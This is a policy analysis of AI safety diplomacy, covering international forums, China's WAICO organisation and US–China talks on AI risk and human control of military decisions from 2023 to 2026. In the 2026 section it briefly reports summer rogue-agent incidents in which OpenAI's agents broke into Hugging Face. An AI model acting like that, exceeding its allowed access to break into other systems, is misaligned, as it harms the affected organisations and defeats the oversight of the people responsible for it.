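Bengio leads both the Panel's report and the one Britain commissioned at Bletchley, so the two are easy to confuse. The Bletchley report is older and longer, and it concentrates on general-purpose AI. Thirty countries backed its first full edition in January 2025, including the United States, China, Britain, Canada, Australia and several EU members. The EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, backed it too. Each backer could nominate an adviser. A government can back the report without accepting every finding.

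China's nominee for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report was Zeng Yi, the head of Beijing-AISI. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua, were senior advisers. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), written by Chinese researchers for Chinese readers, reports that more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026. China, Britain and the EU backed the report again, but the United States did not.

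This is perhaps the best case for the summits. Without Bletchley, Chinese and Western scientists would still have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, but those produce short statements by people who already agree. Advisers to the safety report have to review hundreds of pages of evidence, which governments then receive under the advisers' names. There are also signs that Chinese officials have used the report. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a Brookings discussion in July 2026 said its main categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. The evidence is thin, since the speakers are anonymous and the summary cites no specific rule, but a shared list of dangers would make it easier for the two sides to agree on what to report to each other.

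### Shanghai as a diplomatic venue

China's main AI forum, the World AI Conference (WAIC), began as a trade fair. It opened in Shanghai in 2018 to promote the city's technology industry, and its early guests included Elon Musk and Henry Kissinger. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes how it became more political. The organisers issued a declaration on AI governance in 2024, and China's premier attended in 2024 and 2025.

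At the 2025 conference China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which has 13 proposals. Several would appeal to a Western safety institute: platforms for safety tests that countries recognise mutually, a global framework for sharing information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. The plan did not name anyone to carry these out. Concordia AI noted that China issued it in the conference's name and not directly in the central government's. A year later, experts at CnAISDA's meeting in Shanghai were still discussing how mutual recognition might work.

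The most prominent Western official in 2025 was Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for AI, who called for urgent global action at the opening ceremony. France had organised the Paris summit five months earlier, so her visit continued an existing relationship. China also held a ministerial meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations. The Chinese account focused on development and closing the "AI divide", and mentioned safety only briefly.

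In July 2026 Xi came in person for the first time, with much of the Chinese leadership. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists the other opening speakers as the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres. None represented a Western government. According to Thome, the Western technologists and former officials who had appeared in earlier years were also absent. Some lower-ranking Westerners came, including the delegation members from Britain, the United States and the Netherlands who joined CnAISDA's evening session, but their governments did not publicise the visits.

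| | WAIC 2025 | WAIC 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most senior Chinese speaker | Premier Li Qiang | President Xi Jinping |
| Western speaker at the opening | Anne Bouverot, French presidential envoy | None named in the Chinese account |
| Main Chinese proposal | Global AI Governance Action Plan | New intergovernmental AI organisation |
| UN secretary-general | Video message | Attended and spoke |

The conference became less useful for meeting Western officials just as it became more important to China. One likely reason is that China launched a rival international organisation there, and a Western minister who appeared on stage would have seemed to approve of it.

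Xi's speech still mattered to foreign governments. He repeated his 2025 call for monitoring and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that the speech contains his first known reference to *loss of control* of AI specifically. She is not convinced that he meant the same thing as Western safety researchers, because Chinese officials also use "control" when discussing politics and cybersecurity. Xi also complained about countries that stretch national security to cover AI, clearly referring to American export restrictions.

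*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives two American attendees' differing impressions of Chinese priorities. Paul Triolo calls Xi's comments on safety groundbreaking and sees the country's safety institutes as increasingly capable partners. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that the regulators still care mostly about controlling information. He expects proposals about loss of control to fail and thinks proposals about criminals and terrorists using AI would do better. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Triolo was listening mainly to institutes that study extreme risks, and Graylin to companies and contacts near the regulators. A foreign official who spent the week only with CnAISDA's members could easily overestimate how far the rest of the Chinese system agrees with them.

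### China's new organisation

Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the 2025 conference but gave few details. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. It is outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

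By 12 August China counted 38 founding members of WAICO. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but no G7 or EU members. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China was the first to ratify the agreement, in November. Russia's government accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November. WAICO has a legal text and a host, but it hasn't yet shown what it will do.

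The text itself looks fairly even-handed. Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, explains how the organisation works. Any state may join, and each member has one vote on the council. The council tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. The organisation covers only civilian AI, and safety is among its stated aims.

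Sytnik, who advises on Russia's work in the BRICS group and has no obvious reason to be hostile, also finds several gaps. WAICO has no permanent, independent scientific body, although it intends to help align technical standards. The agreement does not limit the share of the budget one donor can provide, and it does not require a public register of contributions. A government or company that paid for most of the programmes could have far more influence than its one vote gives it.

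Observers disagree about WAICO's purpose. Participants in the Brookings discussion considered it more about "optics" than commitments. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees it as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found such organisations have not been especially successful, but considers this offer more attractive than most. Xi has promised 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. Health or farming ministries in poor countries may care more about these than about the wording of a summit declaration.

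Graylin argues that China does intend to compete, but that WAICO's actual programme of training and computing access closely matches what the UN wants to fund. His argument is probably the stronger one so far, because nothing WAICO has announced would give it control over safety tests or rules for frontier models.

The United States is meanwhile building its own coalition, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. Kazakhstan joined in June and became a founder of WAICO in July. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining a competing Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica, but has not made this a formal rule. Singapore, which also belongs to Pax Silica, was still considering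 China's invitation in August. If the warning became policy, it would put pressure on the countries that can talk to both sides.

### Do forums create contacts, or only reflect them?

People who run and attend forums tend to believe that the main benefit is personal contact. Wan Sie Lee, a Singaporean official responsible for AI safety, said in Shanghai that such platforms create relationships that help to address safety concerns, according to Global Times' *WAIC wraps up with $3.01 billion in expected deals* (2026). There is good evidence that this happens among experts. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue grew out of a conference session in Beijing. Former American officials who had discussed loss of control in Shanghai and Beijing planned to continue those discussions at WAIC 2026, IST reports. Zeng's second study for the World Internet Conference drew contributions from the British Standards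 Institution and from Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who had served on the UN's earlier advisory body on AI.

The evidence that forums have brought governments together is much weaker. American behaviour changed with the president, rather than becoming more cooperative as the meetings accumulated. Under Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, co-sponsored China's UN resolution and backed the safety report. Under Trump, it refused to sign the Paris statement, voted against the Panel and withdrew its backing from the report, even though China's position had changed relatively little.

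China's record also supports the view that forums reflect relations shaped elsewhere, though less clearly. Beijing signs broad declarations almost regardless of its relations with the West, but avoids specific ones that it did not help write. Its diplomats have been invited often since 2023, so exclusion alone does not explain the lack of joint work.

Summits can affect governments whether or not their officials become friendly, because each country has to decide who will represent it and what that person will announce. Britain and the United States unveiled their safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Chinese experts launched CnAISDA in Paris. Xi's first appearance at WAIC may have had a similar effect within China, because every ministry can now cite his speech when it asks for money or staff for AI safety. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks the speech could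 also have made it easier to raise safety in the talks that Beijing and Washington were then preparing.

Those talks are the most useful test because the forums and the bilateral channel were active at the same time. Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue in May 2026, two months before the meetings in Geneva and Shanghai. In July, participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on some specific problem. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they did so in their own talks and not through the Assembly.

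## What came of the first US–China talks, from 2023 to 2025?

Between 2023 and 2025 the United States and China held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva, and reached one notable understanding, that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They agreed to a second round of talks but never held it. Official talks lapsed for more than a year after President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

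### Woodside, November 2023

At the Woodside summit, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through talks between their governments, according to the single sentence on AI in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). They did not announce a date or an agenda. People involved in unofficial dialogues claim some of the credit for AI's inclusion. One told DefenseScoop (2024) that without such meetings AI probably would not have been among the summit's seven results.

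The Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), also records an agreement to hold government talks on AI, but does not mention risk or safety in connection with them. It lists AI with trade, agriculture and climate change as an area of common interest, and records Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were hurting China. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the Chinese wording was vaguer, and advised Washington to watch which Chinese agencies won the contest to lead on AI.

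The two governments had therefore agreed to hold talks, but not on their purpose. The Americans expected to discuss the dangers of advanced models, while the Chinese text left Beijing free to raise export controls at the same meeting.

### Geneva, May 2024

Arranging the meeting took six months. Shortly before it, American officials told reporters not to expect a joint statement or any technical collaboration. One of them also ruled out bargaining over China's main grievance, saying that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", Breaking Defense (2024) reported. According to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, an official said that China's rapid use of AI in its civilian, military and security sectors often undermined American security, and that the talks would let Washington raise this directly.

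On 14 May 2024, about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, led the American team with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent officials.

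Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. American officials had expected the planning agency to share the lead, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024), but it had only a supporting role according to the Chinese account. The science and industry ministries, the Cyberspace Administration and the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission also took part. Neither government's list of participants includes a defence ministry.

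The White House (2024) published the American account of the meeting, and CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) is the official English version of the Chinese account.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the talks | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" in AI |
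| Global governance | Build consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Agree on a global framework and standards, with the UN as the main channel |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The disagreement about the UN was probably a bigger obstacle than the complaints. The two governments could voice their complaints and move on, but they could not easily work together on rules while disagreeing about who should write them. In a Sandia National Laboratories report, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) suggest that China prefers the UN partly to stop Washington from controlling global safety standards by itself.

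### Why Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, that the discussion drifted from AI risks into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. They recommend that each country send both senior officials and technical specialists next time.

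The description of the Chinese team is only partly right. A diplomat led it, but officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry, which regulate AI and the companies that build it, also attended. The American team wasn't obviously more technical, since Chhabra and Center held security and diplomatic posts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* directly contradicts Brookings. It argues that the meeting sorely lacked technical expertise and that neither side had institutions with both the skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results.

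The two sides seem to have differed more in their aims than in their qualifications. Center told NPR in September 2026 that the Americans had taken the presidents' mandate seriously while the Chinese, though courteous, had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" (WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026)). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a technology as a trap. Beijing had some reason for this suspicion in 2024, when the United States was already limiting China's access to advanced chips and refused to discuss the policy.

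American officials also disagree about why the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI. Sullivan believes the doubts were sincere, because Chinese leaders cared more about using AI throughout the economy than about building a system that could outthink people. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, is sceptical of Chinese claims to have little interest in such systems or knowledge of their risks, noting that Chinese engineers follow American work closely. If Sullivan is right, better evidence about the risks might have changed the conversation, but if Remler is right, the delegation already understood them and had other reasons for not engaging. It is hard to tell who is right because the public accounts of the meeting come almost entirely from Americans.

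### What did the delegations discuss?

Accounts of the Geneva talks conflict most over whether they covered military AI and nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander state that the talks focused on military uses of AI. Neither readout mentions these uses, and both describe a general exchange about risks and governance. The Japan Times reported that officials from both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer. But in a report on the Lima summit six months later, VOV World said the Geneva talks were not believed to have touched on the subject.

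The last two reports may both be partly true. Officials could have agreed that an accidental nuclear war would be terrible without discussing what either country should promise about its own weapons. The Brookings claim is harder to accept, given the readouts and the fact that neither defence ministry was on the published lists. Before the meeting, an American official promised to discuss "the full range of risks" and would not say whether nuclear weapons would be a priority.

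In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan, the former adviser, concedes that the Geneva talks produced no significant results. He says the two sides did identify critical areas of risk that needed more work, but he does not name them.

### The second round

Sullivan went to Beijing in August 2024 for two days of talks with Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat. According to the Chinese account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, the two governments agreed to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue. The account lists this last among the planned contacts, next to a call between military commanders, and gives no date for it. Sullivan also discussed AI safety with Xi during the trip, but Camp and Bachman found no specific result on AI in the American account of that meeting.

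The second round did not take place. Concordia AI wrote in May 2026 that the two sides had not formally discussed AI risks since the agreements of 2024, and in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, it described a "two year freeze". The reason is unclear. The American presidential election was ten weeks away when Sullivan met Wang, so Chinese officials may have preferred to wait for the result before preparing another meeting with a team that might soon leave office.

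### The Lima statement

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before (White House transcript, 2024).

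The first account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same words about nuclear weapons as the American version. It leaves out that the leaders wanted to address the risks of AI systems and that they stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". Later that day the ministry published a fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both points in almost the same terms. Beijing evidently accepted the wording but chose to give the nuclear sentence more prominence.

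The Lima statement committed the United States to almost nothing new. The US had already promised to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons in 2022, both in its own nuclear policy and in a joint document with Britain and France for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 2024 a State Department official urged China to make the same promise, according to RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies. The statement was therefore mainly a Chinese concession, and Sullivan says it took more than a year to negotiate. China also visibly departed from a partner's position by accepting it, since Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies.

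Sullivan's timeline weakens Concordia's claim that the Lima understanding came out of the May meeting in Geneva, because negotiations that lasted more than a year must have begun well before then. The experts who discussed the principle in unofficial talks may also have helped. Deccan Herald reported that Sullivan had originally hoped to go much further, with a global accord that AI could never authorise a nuclear strike without a human in the decision.

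The statement is political rather than legal. MacCarthy and Schonander note that it was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's. They argue that the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the principle, but that each had its own reasons for following it.

The sentence does not define "human control" or contain the words "artificial intelligence", which appear only in the surrounding text. It covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, so AI could still shape the intelligence and advice behind that decision, as Qi Haotian warned, or guide a missile after launch. The text does not commit the two sides to keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, although the Los Angeles Times described them as having agreed to do so.

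The separate sentence on military AI is even weaker, because both governments can describe almost any weapons programme as prudent and responsible. The leaders did not set up a working group to develop either point.

**The Lima principle has no verification.** Inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but Sullivan points out that it is far harder to count algorithms or discover everything an algorithm can do. To check the principle, each country would have to show a rival the software and procedures through which its leader receives warnings and sends a launch order. These are among its most closely guarded secrets, because an enemy who understood how they work could try to disable them. Engineers could also change the software after the inspectors left.

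Neither government had much reason to demand such checks in 2024. A leader who values control over nuclear weapons is unlikely to hand it to a machine, so each side could expect the other to keep the promise anyway. For the same reason, the promise probably changed little in practice. Verification would matter more if faster weapons and military AI left less time for decisions, because commanders might then automate more of those decisions. Center advised the officials who took up the talks in 2026 to have a way to "test, press and verify" anything China agrees to. Neither the Lima statement nor the American promise of 2022 would meet that standard.

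### Why the talks lapsed in 2025

The incoming Trump administration dropped the dialogue without announcing that it was ending, although Sullivan had urged it to continue the talks. He found its view of AI "far more laissez-faire". In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety and replaced it with one that made American dominance in AI the goal. Camp and Bachman wrote that by April the administration had not commented on whether it would talk to China about AI safety.

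The people who had run the talks were also gone. Asia Society reports that neither the Geneva channel nor Center's post at the State Department survived the change of government. It blames this mainly on the channel having been run by diplomats and White House officials rather than by an institution with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. A permanent office would have kept better records and contacts, but it could have kept the dialogue going only if the president had wanted one. The American AI safety institute survived under a new name, and it spent 2025 testing Chinese models rather than talking to their developers.

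The mood in Washington was also unfavourable. DeepSeek released its R1 model the month Trump took office, and many Americans took it as a sign that their lead in AI was shrinking. Geopolitechs observes that the two governments' dealings on AI came to centre on chip controls and computing power. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

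Michael Kratsios rejected global AI governance in New Delhi, much as he had at the UN Security Council in September 2025. This position did not rule out talks with China alone, because two governments can compare safety tests without giving power to an international body. But the administration showed no public interest in doing so.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, for the first time in Trump's second term. Xi said the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, according to AI Safety in China. The American side did not acknowledge discussing AI, and both accounts of the meeting dealt mainly with trade. In Geneva, Chinese officials had changed the subject when the Americans wanted to discuss AI risks, whereas in South Korea Xi raised AI himself, though in very general terms.

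Concordia thought the remark might show that Beijing wanted to resume the dialogue. That is reasonable, but Xi had also called AI an area of common interest at Woodside, and his officials then showed little interest in the American agenda in Geneva. This time Xi did not mention safety or propose a meeting, so Washington could ignore the remark without rejecting an offer. The two presidents did not agree to restart official talks until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

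## What did the United States and China agree in 2026?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Both governments put these commitments in writing in September, in nearly the same words, but neither has published a signed agreement on AI. Other results have been reported by only one side. They include Trump's "joint guardrails" and an understanding that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI.

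### Why Washington returned to talks

The talks between the two presidents followed alarm about hacking. By May 2026, Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, and urged the financial sector to prepare. A Carnegie Endowment essay, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), came out the day before the presidents met in Beijing. It argued that Chinese models would probably soon have similar abilities, and that people could misuse a powerful model from any country to cause catastrophe anywhere.

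American regulators can do little about a model that a Chinese company releases, so even an administration that disliked AI regulation had a reason to talk to Beijing. The threat to banks may also explain why the Treasury Secretary became the most visible American supporter of the talks.

Political conditions for talks had also improved. Trade relations had been fairly stable since autumn 2025, and the presidents were planning several meetings. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in America's lead over China gave him more room to approve discussions on AI (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times). In 2025 American policymakers had seen the race with China as a reason not to talk.

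The United States and China had decided to talk before the rogue-agent incidents of the summer, but the incidents changed the agenda. In May, Bessent had spoken mainly about keeping the strongest models away from non-state actors. By September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, he was naming runaway agents first among the risks he wanted to discuss. An American company had built those agents, so Washington, rather than Beijing, might now have to explain an accident.

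### Beijing, May

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. He said both countries needed to promote the technology's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It lists an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases worth at least $17 billion a year, and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. But AI Safety in China reported that Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

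Asia Society took the lack of a parallel American statement as an early sign that Washington was less prepared for the talks than Beijing. Another, simpler explanation is that the White House wrote its fact sheet to show what Trump had won for American workers, farmers and industry, and talks with China about a technology he wanted to dominate didn't fit that message.

Officials took four months to arrange the first session. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) repeated a Reuters report that they would meet before Xi's visit to Washington.

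### New York, 20 September

The first session took place in New York, when Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for their eighth round of economic and trade consultations. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), is about trade apart from one sentence saying that the teams also discussed AI. Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesman called the discussion the two countries' first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

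Bessent told the television network CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency line for AI safety incidents, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. He hoped they would start to discuss protocols, so that both governments had the same understanding of the main risks. He said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

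In the same interview, Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said that AI laboratories could slow down whenever they wanted. He did not promise that the government would make the company do anything. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the Chinese government would probably want to know what the US government itself intended to do.

### Washington, 23–25 September

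Xi's state visit produced the year's only AI commitments that appear in both governments' texts. The American text is a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which the White House released late on the last night of the visit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's main sentences on AI, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its other points on AI. The Chinese text is a list of eight results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

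| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
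| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such point |

The two governments' sentences on the dialogue and the channel match so closely that officials almost certainly negotiated the wording together. This is an improvement on Geneva in 2024, when the governments gave very different accounts of their meeting.

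The two texts differ most clearly in what they call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House wrote that both leaders had accepted the term, and Trump said in November that Xi liked it too. But Chinese officials have continued to write "AI".

This difference does little harm while both governments mean the same systems, but it could cause confusion later because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that is far more capable than people. An official who read "SI incident" in that sense might decide that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent did not qualify. Neither text defines an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained how serious an event would have to be to count as one, or what each side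 would tell the other.

The texts also don't specify who should attend the dialogue, how often it should meet or whether it should produce anything. The governments promised an exchange of views, so either could keep that promise by sending officials to listen.

Xi wanted broader cooperation. At the White House he told Trump that their countries had even more reason to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should combine their strengths "rather than guarding against each other". He also called for joint work against misuse and for human control of the technology, according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026). His call to combine strengths is partly about American restrictions on chips, and it has no equivalent in the agreed sentences.

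The Chinese list ends with a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter if an AI accident involved armed forces, but the list does not connect it to the AI channel.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from growing. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still saw the dialogue as a way for the two governments to understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

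### Bessent's speech, 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

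An exchange of best practices requires little of either government. American officials could explain how they test a model for hacking skills without sharing the results, and Chinese officials could listen without promising to run the same test. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended almost exactly this, a modest exchange of technical methods with no negotiation, because they thought the two countries could not reach anything like an arms control deal.

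Four days before the speech, Bessent and Greer held a video call with He Lifeng. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), records "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions. It refers only to "key economic and trade issues" and does not mention AI, so the officials may have prepared the AI session elsewhere.

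### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year at the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of Pacific Rim economies. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump. The US government had not published an account of the talks when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared shortly afterwards, so the American version has to come from what Trump and Bessent told journalists on 20 November.

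| Subject | Chinese written account | American remarks to the press |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against them | Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" |
| Human control | Xi said AI must always remain under it | Bessent said people must always be involved in military decisions |
| Military AI | Not mentioned | Bessent said AI should not act autonomously in major military actions |
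| Next step | An action plan for the relationship as a whole | No details or date for the guardrails |

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), presents the action plan as an agreement between the two sides but attributes the sentence on AI to Xi alone. It does not include Trump's reply. NDTV wrote that both sides had promised greater cooperation on AI, which goes further than the Chinese text.

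Trump said at a White House press conference that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi would therefore make some guardrails together. He did not say what these would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in the two countries, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He could have meant limits on dangerous models, or only the incident channel he had already accepted in September.

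### The reported understanding on military decisions

Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him putting it in three ways:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes
- SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"
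- neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These promises differ. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, while the other two might allow the drone to choose if a commander had approved the operation. Being "involved" is also a weak requirement, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds would meet it.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, worries about this kind of approval. He says China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. He also says researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which quotes him,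 reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times (2026). The declaration would have been an obvious place for a sentence on AI in military decisions. Perhaps Russia objected, or perhaps Trump and Xi had discussed the idea too generally for officials to put it into words.

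The understanding reached in Lima in 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments published the same sentence. Nobody can hold Xi to the broader version Bessent described until China confirms it. Xi's public call for AI to remain under human control is compatible with Bessent's account, though Xi has made similar calls without mentioning the military. Bessent attended the meeting and had no obvious reason to invent an agreement, so the presidents probably said something of the kind, but it is much less certain that they meant the same thing.

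### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear whether officials held the AI session promised for November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, said that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing it under the trade mechanism. It said their teams had discussed the agenda and participants several times, online and in person. The report gave the deadline as the fourth quarter, whereas both September texts mention November, so its details need some caution. It named no delegates, and there is no confirmed list of participants or result from that date.

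The promised exchange may have been the presidents' conversation. The Korea Times interpreted the American wording in September as a reference to the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said on 10 November that the meeting there would advance the dialogue. If so, the two governments kept their promise on 19 November, with Bessent present. But two presidents with Taiwan, trade and drugs on their agenda could not have spent long comparing ways to test a model. If the September promise meant a working session between officials, that session remains unconfirmed.

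Trump and Xi will probably meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In September each leader said he intended to attend the summit the other was hosting. Neither the September texts nor the Chinese account of Shenzhen includes any AI task for Miami. Trade is more urgent. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, expects Chinese negotiators to spend the time before the summit trying to stop further American export controls. The presidents could still make some progress on AI with little effort, for instance by naming the offices at each end of the incident channel or writing down the military understanding.

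### An AI dialogue inside trade talks

Unusually, the dialogue is part of the mechanism through which Bessent and He Lifeng negotiate tariffs, whereas diplomats and White House security officials ran the Geneva talks. According to Asia Society, the 2026 dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations that Trump had put Bessent in charge of.

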